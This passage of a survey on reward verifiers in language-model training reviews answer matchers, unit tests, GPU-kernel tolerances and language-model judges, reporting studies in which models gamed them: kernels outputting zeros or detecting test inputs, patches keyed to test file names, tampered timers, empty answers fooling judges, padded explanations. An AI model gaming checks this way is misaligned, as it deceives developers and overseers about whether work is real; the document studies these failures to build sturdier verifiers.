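| Numerical comparison: checks that numbers are close to a reference | Rounding differences | False accepts, when the tolerance is large compared with the correct values |

### Matching answers

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the known solution. It handles only the variations that its programmers thought of. For example, a matcher may treat 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes", as different answers (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025). Wrong answers seldom match the solution by accident, so false accepts are rare. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct. The same matchers reject 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers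 on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false rejects without marking answers by hand. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, even though Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle. Two of the four were configurations of the same software library, and they disagreed on about half of the answers.

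Most of the errors had trivial causes. That library's default configuration accepted 79.9% of the rewritten answers, and spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93% of its failures. Another checker accepted 87.3% and never judged a correct answer wrong, but it crashed or timed out on the rest. These rewritings occur in different proportions in real responses, so the figures show how much checkers differ but not how often each one errs in use.

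Models can often learn to avoid systematic false rejects, but these errors still harm training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, correcting a matcher's false rejects raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### Testing programs on a few inputs

Two correct programs may have no line in common, so unit tests check only a program's outputs. Any program that gives the right outputs on the tested inputs passes, even if it is wrong on other inputs. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* took a small model's programs that had passed and ran them on a larger set of about 105 tests per problem, and 15.3% of those programs failed.

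Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for incorrect patches (code changes) that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and the project's own tests check the fix. For each of 49 tasks, a language model read the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the correct fix, then tried to write a patch that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the correct one and called a task hackable if the two behaved differently on any input tried. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, 11 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

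Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5%, from an earlier version of this audit. Rajan lowered that figure after finding that, on three of the 14 tasks first counted as hackable, the attacker had passed only by reproducing the correct fix. The new figures may still be too high, because a patch that behaves differently from the reference is not always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes gives rates of 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker was also shown the correct fix, which a model in training would not have. When Rajan withheld it from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

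Some of the passing patches were plainly fake. One applied security settings only to the exact file names that appear in the tests, and another changed its behavior depending on whether a test was running. Wrong fixes also get into training data. Rajan examined 873 test-passing patches that developers had used to train an open coding model. All of them differed from the reference fix, and a language model reviewing the evidence classified 60 (6.9%) as wrong. Two other estimates, based on a second model's review, were 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the classifications.

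Tests can also reject correct solutions, for example by checking details that the task never specified. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the fake patches, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix.

### The KernelBench flaw

Programs that produce long lists of numbers need a more forgiving check. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. KernelBench is a widely used benchmark in which language models write kernels to replace operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and score by how much faster theirs run. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so a correct kernel rarely matches the reference exactly. KernelBench therefore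 uses a standard PyTorch comparison, which Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, writes as

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|

Here *x* is the kernel's output, *y* is the reference value, *a* is the absolute tolerance and *r* is the relative tolerance. For bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.01. An output of *x* = 0 then passes whenever |y| is at most 0.0101. A kernel that returns only zeros will therefore pass if every reference value is smaller than that.

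Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found four such problems among the 60 they examined:

| Problem | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at bf16 (tolerance 0.01) | Zeros pass at 32-bit precision (tolerance 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
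| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive values that add up to 1. The rows in this problem have 393,216 entries, so the average correct value is about 0.0000025. The tolerance is about 4,000 times as large.

Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own results passed because of this flaw. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of to whole rows. Each row then added up to 384 instead of 1, so a typical value was 384 times too large, but it was still only about 0.001, which kept the error well within the tolerance. KernelBench scored this kernel as 1.74 times faster than the baseline, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. The researchers investigated it only because a speedup that large is physically impossible for an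 operation limited by memory speed.

KernelBench also has a check for cheating, but it flags kernels that call existing library functions, and these two called none. Both kernels turned up in ordinary sampling, from models that nobody had trained against the tolerance. A model trained on KernelBench scores would probably find the same flaw and produce such kernels more often.

### Measuring error relative to the output

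No single lower value for the absolute tolerance would suit every problem. At 32-bit precision the tolerance is already 100 times lower, and zeros still pass on two of the four problems. Rejecting zeros on the softmax problem would require an absolute tolerance below about 0.000004.

Lowering the absolute tolerance to 0.000004 would reject legitimate kernels elsewhere. Suppose a kernel stores 1.003 and 0.999 in bf16 before subtracting them. Both round to 1, so the result is 0 instead of 0.004. If the other entries in the output are close to 1, an error of 0.004 is harmless, and the present tolerance allows it. The lower tolerance would allow an error of only about 0.00004 for this entry, roughly a hundredth of the rounding error.

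Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the total error with the total size of the correct output:

Error = ‖x − y‖ / ‖y‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. They require this to be below 2%. Multiplying both outputs by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, which is why the measure is called scale-invariant. An array of zeros always has an error of 100%, however small the correct values are. The block-by-block softmax has an error of about 38,000%, and the kernel that wrote 0.3% of its output has an error of almost 100%. Rounding to bf16 changes each number by at most about 0.4%, so it can pass easily. The subtraction in the example also passes, because its error is small compared with the output as a whole.

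Agarwal and colleagues also require the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest correct value, and the kernel to fill about as much of its output as the reference does. Where the operation has a known property, they test that too. For example, checking that each softmax row adds up to 1 exposes both faulty kernels without any comparison to a reference.

The scale-invariant measure can still miss errors when one output contains values of very different sizes. If half the correct entries are near 1 and half are near 0.01, a kernel that replaces the small half with zeros has a total error of about 1%, and its largest error is about 1% of the largest value. It would pass both numerical checks. The measure is also undefined when the correct output is all zeros, because the formula divides by zero. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed three KernelBench problems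 of this kind, since a kernel that returns only zeros is correct on them.

Relative tolerances suit rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers, but not answers that should be exact. One of the mathematics checkers in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of 0.0001. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the correct answer was smaller.

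### Lower precision and untested inputs

A tolerance meant for rounding can also hide a deliberate loss of precision. Storing a number between 1 and 2 in fp16, another 16-bit format, causes an error of up to 0.0005. That is about 8,000 times the error of the 32-bit format but still within a tolerance of 0.001. A kernel can therefore run faster by doing a 32-bit calculation in 16 bits and converting the result back, and still pass the check.

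*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was the most common exploit when AI agents optimised kernels for a 235-problem benchmark built at the chipmaker NVIDIA. It appeared in 259 submissions, or 6.4% of the total. The benchmark's checks rejected 14.5% of submissions overall. Many of the other exploits interfered with the timing. For example, 3.3% of submissions replaced the functions that measure time, and 2.5% put work in a separate GPU queue that the timer did not track.

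Some tasks do not need 32 bits, so using lower precision is not always cheating. Lin and colleagues allow it if the output has the right format and meets a tight tolerance. To set most of these tolerances, they run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs and multiply that by 1.25, so the margin is based on measured benign variation. Sarkar says that people usually choose the tolerances in other benchmarks by hand and make them 10 to 1,000 times larger than the errors a correct kernel makes.

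No tolerance can catch a kernel that is exactly right on every tested input and wrong elsewhere. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's standard test inputs for it are never negative, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised a test input by its size and returned that input unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report that this kernel scored a 374-fold speedup. They caught such kernels by also testing negated and rescaled inputs.

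Honest mistakes can pass for the same reason. Sarkar planted bugs in nine kernels, and all nine passed a check that used a single input size. One softmax kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen sizes but on none of 10 regular ones, because its bug affected only rows that did not fill a whole block of memory. Since Sarkar planted the bugs, the experiment shows what such a check can miss but not how often language models make these mistakes.

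### Leaky tests that did little harm

Training on a leaky verifier does not always make a model worse. The MBPP study used GRPO to train two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems. One version's reward came from the original, leaky tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from a larger set of about 105 per problem. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points. After five runs of 400 steps each, the 95% upper limit on the loss of accuracy was 0.75 points.

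On problems where the study had found leaks before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the others. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false accept, so GRPO gave positive advantage only to programs that should have failed.

Even so, the share of false accepts did not grow when the study extended training to 800 steps. Most of the mistakes also appeared before training. On 9 of the 11 problems with persistent false accepts that the study examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false accepts as among the trained models'. On the problem with the most persistent false accepts, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single exploit.

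The average may hide some damage. On the 47 held-out problems with leaks, the model trained on the leaky tests finished 1.6 points behind. But a handful of problems account for most of that gap, and the gap did not clearly recur in two other model families. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might give a different result.

### Which leaks get exploited

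*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* was much less reassuring. It studied agents built on three frontier models, which repeatedly revised their code against public tests while the researchers kept other tests hidden. It found reward hacking in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on a second benchmark. These experiments differ from the MBPP study in models, tasks and kind of search, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. But several differences between the leaks probably matter.

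The effect of a false accept on training depends partly on the size of its reward. On MBPP, a false accept gets the same reward as a correct program, so when both appear in a group, training does not favour the wrong one. A benchmark that rewards speed can give a far larger reward to a kernel that skips the work than to a correct one. Suppose a group contains three correct kernels with speedups of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a fake one with a speedup of 283. If the reward is the speedup, the fake kernel's GRPO advantage is 1.73 and each correct kernel's is about −0.58. Training then discourages all three correct kernels almost equally, including the fastest.

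Capping the reward reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 with a reward between 0 and 1 and a fixed absolute tolerance of 0.001. Under their formula, a correct kernel with a speedup of 1.2 earns 0.60, while a fake kernel with a speedup of 283 would earn 1.00. They also used a program and a language model to screen for cheating. None of the six types of cheating they identified involved the tolerance, but their numerical check would have accepted zeros wherever the correct values were below 0.001.

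A leak is also more useful to a model if the same trick works on many problems. Lower precision can speed up many kernels, whereas gaps in MBPP's tests rarely carry over between problems. The model must also produce the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it, as with the trigger words in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

Some graders accept wrong outputs that take as much work to produce as correct ones. Rajan took correct outputs from 40 scientific computing tasks, corrupted them in known ways and submitted them to the tasks' graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including a physical map with every value multiplied by 1.34. Yet single-attempt attacks by a language model beat none of these five graders, and a more persistent AI attacker failed on the four that it finished. A model must compute the correct map before it can multiply it by 1.34, whereas it can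 submit an array of zeros without calculating anything.

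## Language-model judges and rubrics

Answer matchers reject correct answers written in ways their programmers did not foresee, and no ordinary program can mark an essay or medical advice. Developers therefore often use a language model, called a judge, as the verifier. A judge can recognise a correct answer in almost any wording, but it also accepts some outputs that contain no answer. Some models trained against judges have ended up producing almost only such outputs.

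### How a judge grades

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the answers agree. A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative judge gives only the verdict. Some judges must decide whether the policy's answer is correct without a reference answer.

Questions without a single right answer need a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is

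Reward = weight of credited criteria / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for listing the warning signs of a heart attack, 3 for advising the reader to call an ambulance, and 2 for naming a drug and its dose. A response that meets only the first two criteria earns 8 of 10 points, a score of 0.8. If it also names the drug but omits the dose, and the judge credits the third criterion anyway, this false accept raises the score to 1.0.

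### Why judges lean towards accepting

Gupta and Joshi summarise tests by Cai, Wang and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and still rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Youden's index was therefore about 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the judge. Random errors would only slow training, but many of the judge's errors are not random.

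To accept an unfamiliar wording, a judge has to infer what the writer meant, and it can infer things that the response doesn't contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36% of them, the response met only part of the criterion, such as naming a drug but not its dose. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or left out. In 29%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim. The weaker of two judges made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

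Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that erred toward strictness rather than leniency, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

Besides nearly acceptable responses, such as one that lacks only the dose, judges accept outputs with no content, such as a single symbol or a generic phrase introducing reasoning that never follows. According to Gupta and Joshi, such outputs passed 80.6% of the time on average with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with OpenAI's o1. These models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better, but a policy can exploit a judge if even one kind of empty output passes reliably.

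### Collapse onto empty answers

Gupta and Joshi describe two training experiments in which policies found outputs that judges wrongly accept. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short opener, with no reasoning or answer after it. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH competition problems collapsed. The policies mostly stopped writing anything, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. Empty outputs made up 88% of the false accepts.

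As with the trigger words in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy gets more reward from empty answers than from real attempts whenever the judge accepts the empty ones more often, which is most likely on hard problems. Once the policy writes only empty answers that pass, the reward does not push it back toward solving problems.

Half of the runs avoided collapse, probably because of chance differences in what the policies wrote early on. Retraining the judge on the outputs that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but newly discovered outputs could still fool it.

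### A better test score and a worse outcome

*From Accuracy to Robustness* shows that a judge can become more accurate on a fixed test and more exploitable in training. In its experiments, a rule-based matcher checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter generative judge reviewed only the answers the matcher rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this hybrid verifier averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the matcher alone.

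The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers that the matcher had rejected, this raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. GPT-4o, whose verdicts agreed closely with those of human markers, graded samples of the policy's answers during training as a check on the rewards. The training reward and GPT-4o's reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged, GPT-4o's reward fell steeply, and the run collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Even the run's best checkpoint scored only 55.6.

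A discriminative verifier called xVerify-3B did not have this problem. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy was still improving on AIME at the end. The researchers also tested the verifiers on meaningless or misleading answers to 471 problems. The table gives the range of acceptance rates across six types of such answers:

| Verifier | Kind | False accept rate |
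|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B judge | Generative | 5.3–25.5% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B judge | Generative | 10.6–35.0% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | Discriminative | 0–0.4% |
| xVerify, 3B | Discriminative | 0–1.1% |

The smallest verifier, xVerify, was the most resistant, so size does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that generative judges are more vulnerable because text in the answer can influence the reasoning they write before their verdict, a step that discriminative verifiers skip. This is plausible, but xVerify was also trained differently from the other judges, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

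The original judge was nearly as easy to fool as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy never exploited it. The researchers suspect their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger policy could exploit the same judge.

### Credit that a response did not earn

A rubric splits the reward among many criteria, so a policy can gradually accumulate false accepts while most of its responses still look reasonable. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics without affecting training.

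Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it:

| Domain and judge | Wrongly credited before training | Wrongly refused before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
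| Medical, strong | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Science, weak | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no trend |

The two middle columns are shares of all criteria, so they understate the false accept and false reject rates. The last column probably understates the problem too, because a credit counted as wrong only if no panel member accepted it.

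The share of new credits that are wrong could rise even if the judge became no easier to fool, because a policy eventually runs out of criteria it can honestly meet, and the judge's mistakes then make up more of the new credits. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak medical judge. Mahmoud and colleagues could run each setting only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

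### Telling a biased judge from an exploited one

A judge that overrates every response equally does no damage, but one that overrates long responses teaches the policy to pad. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this by treating the judge's score as a sum:

Score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases planted in judges, after 68 to 478 steps. The policies took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

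*Rubric Dropout* (2026) bases a test on the same reasoning. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the policy's responses alongside the training judge. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant, so it cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. If the two judges' scores move apart during training, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

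The test works only if the stronger judge doesn't share the weakness, but judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the stronger reference judge. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark this way.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write responses, and compare the probability the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, the measure stopped improving partway through training, around the time the panel's reward peaked, while the training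 reward kept rising.

### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a poor response because the rubric is faulty. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes two faults that replacing the judge would not fix: a criterion can have a loophole, or the set of criteria might not cover some bad behaviour that emerges in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two sources of error by having the same three frontier models compare the strong-judge medical policy with the original model, first with the rubric and then without it. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but chose the original model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

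Criteria that rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

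This pattern suggests that the imbalance caused the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights to test this. Quality fell less with a better judge: in a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. The remaining loss is what one would expect from the rubric, although preferences shared by the three frontier models could also contribute.

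### An experiment with an exact true reward

In all these studies, the estimate of true quality comes from another model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* instead uses a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. The policy, a language model with 4 billion parameters, has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check all of them and identify exactly which features determined each decision.

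The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall is the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation cites. If three features determined a decision and the explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the reward is 0.55 before any penalties.

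The researchers built seven flawed verifiers and trained the policy against each for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored the same outputs. Selection error is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The policy started with a true reward of 0.731, and where the table gives two final values, they come from separate runs:

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Final true reward |
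|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the decision word | 50% | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Measures recall but not precision | 13% | 0.692 |
| Noisy extraction | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
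| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to identify cited features | 9% | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. The eight-feature explanation above would get full marks, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The policy learned to pad its explanations this way. In the first run, its score from this verifier reached 0.940 on 96 held-out cases, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The word count of the explanations did not increase, so a length penalty would not have caught the padding.

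The language-model judge did no measurable harm. It initially overrated the policy's explanations, scoring them 0.884 on average instead of 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit this. But the judge usually ranked the explanations correctly, and by the end the policy did as well as those trained on the exact reward. This result comes from a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cites.

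### Auditing a verifier before training

Measuring selection error requires no training. The researchers wrote explanations whose true rewards they knew, including padded and incomplete ones, and had each verifier score them. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

Selection error alone would have ranked the outcome-only verifier as the most harmful, at 50%. In training, it quickly gave every output full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing and its true reward changed little. The researchers therefore multiplied selection error by the share of steps that gave a learning signal, which they could estimate from a short pilot run. The loss of true reward, compared with training on the exact verifier, was roughly

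Loss = β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

with β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. If selection error is 20% and 60% of steps give a signal, the predicted loss is 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. An optimistic verifier pays the policy for bad behaviour that it can learn to repeat, whereas a pessimistic one mostly fails to pay for good behaviour.

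The researchers fitted this formula to 13 runs they had already completed, then repeated the experiment with different software, hardware and models. The effects were in the same direction. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward in all 10 new runs, by more than two standard errors in 7 of them, and optimistic verifiers again did more harm for the same selection error.

The effect sizes did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused a loss of about 0.22 in the original experiment but only 0.02 to 0.10 in the new runs, and β fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The researchers tested several explanations, including the model's numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for the difference. Only the policy's initial ability had a clear effect. When they gave a second model more preliminary training, its loss rose from 0.02 to 0.09, which suggests that a policy must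 be fairly competent before it can exploit the flaw. The audit can therefore help a developer choose between verifiers, but it cannot predict how large a loss each will cause.

The audit included padded explanations in its test cases, so it could expose a verifier that ignores padding. A similar audit of a mathematics judge would miss the judge's tendency to accept empty answers unless the test cases included some.

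### Accuracy changes with the model under test

Even a thorough audit measures a judge's accuracy on only one set of answers, and other models make different mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's answers without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false accept rate rose from 32% to 83%.

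Weak models tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation by having another model look for surface errors in the answers. They found fewer in those from stronger models.

The drop is easy to overlook because accepted answers can become more reliable at the same time. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones. About 55% of the accepted answers are then correct, 25 percentage points above the model's own accuracy. Now suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 97% of its correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are correct, but that is only two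 points above the model's own accuracy, and Youden's index has fallen from 0.58 to 0.14.

A larger judge does not necessarily fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank as the models being graded became stronger. Judges often grade an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, so they also struggle with problems they cannot solve. In Gupta and Joshi's study, judges rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

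This comparison covers different models at one time, not one policy during training, and the judges had no reference answers. A judge with a reference may lose less accuracy, because it can compare final answers without following the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same drift is still only a hypothesis for such judges. But reinforcement learning is meant to make a model stronger, so a judge tested on the initial policy's answers may be much less accurate on the final policy's.

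A single accuracy figure is therefore useful mainly for ruling out bad judges. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking an independent reward alongside the training reward. Two measurements may still be too few to catch a problem in time. The fine-tuned mathematics judge's reward tracked GPT-4o's for about 450 iterations before the policy exploited the judge, so a check at iteration 400 would probably have found nothing wrong.

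## Does tightening the criterion help?

When an audit shows that a verifier accepts too much, the obvious remedy is to make it stricter. "Tightening" can mean three different operations, and they remove different false accepts:

| Operation | Example | False accepts it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Requiring a higher similarity score or a smaller numerical error | Those near the threshold |
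| Reshaping the acceptance region | Retraining a classifier on examples it should reject | Those that resemble the new examples |
| Checking another property | Testing whether a finger is alive, or whether a program gives the same result twice | Those that lack the property, whatever they score |

A stricter threshold lowered one DeepMasterPrint's success rate from 77% to 22.5%, and retraining biometric classifiers on noise removed most of the space they accepted that contained no real samples. Neither change would stop a silicone cast of the owner's finger. Detecting the cast requires a separate test of whether the finger is alive.

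### Narrower tolerances

Egashira and colleagues moved the threshold in their arithmetic experiment. Some of their flawed verifiers accepted any answer whose relative error was below a limit:

Relative error = |answer − correct value| / |correct value|

If the correct value is 80, a limit of 1 accepts anything between 0 and 160, and a limit of 0.1 accepts anything between 72 and 88. Accuracy on new questions after training was:

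| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts relative errors below 1 | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts relative errors below 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |

Making the tolerance ten times narrower raised accuracy by only two to four points. The models were still 16 and 39 points below the accuracy they reached with the exact verifier.

A nearly correct sum is much easier to produce than a correct one. A model that gets one digit wrong usually stays well within 10% of the right answer. By about step 50 of 500, almost all the models' remaining wrong answers were within the tolerance, so the false accept rate approached 100%. Nearly all outputs then earned the same reward, and the models stopped improving. A narrower tolerance raises the precision a model needs before this happens, but the model still has no incentive to become more precise than the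 tolerance requires.

A model that starts out more capable can do even worse. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way, its accuracy fell at every tolerance they tried except 0.0001, where it levelled off. They suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding such answers taught it little, though that would explain a lack of progress better than a decline.

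They also cut the tolerated interval in half, keeping only the part above or the part below the correct answer. The one-sided verifier accepted only answers that the two-sided one would also have accepted, so it made fewer false accepts at the start. Yet it led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo3-7B.

Egashira and colleagues think that the one-sided interval pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the correct value is 100 and a model's answers scatter by up to 4 either side of their centre. A verifier that accepts 90 to 110 passes all of them if they centre on 100, so training doesn't move the model away from 100. A verifier that accepts 100 to 110 has a smaller range, but the correct value lies on the edge of that range, so the verifier rejects about half of those answers. It passes all of them if they centre on 105, so training moves the model towards 105.

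### Checking a different property

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, changed what the verifier checks. KernelBench's usual test compares a kernel's output with a reference on a few random inputs of one fixed size. Shah and Shrestha built a verifier with twelve checks, which also cover other input sizes and extreme values. Where a check needs a tolerance, they derive it from the way rounding errors build up. For a sum of *N* numbers, it is roughly

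Tolerance ≈ 4 × ε × √N × scale

where ε is the rounding error of the number format and the scale reflects the size of the values. For 10,000 numbers at 32-bit precision, this gives about 0.00005 times the scale.

Other checks have no tolerance. One feeds the kernel infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0) and requires its output to have them in the same places as the reference output. Another runs the kernel five times on the same input and requires identical results. The verifier also checks for kernels that return memory their next run will overwrite.

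Shah and Shrestha applied the verifier to 2,638 kernels that another system's own pipeline had already accepted, and compared the verdicts with KernelBench's check at a tolerance of 0.01:

| | Passes the new verifier | Fails the new verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Passes KernelBench's check | 985 | 1,487 |
| Fails KernelBench's check | 14 | 152 |

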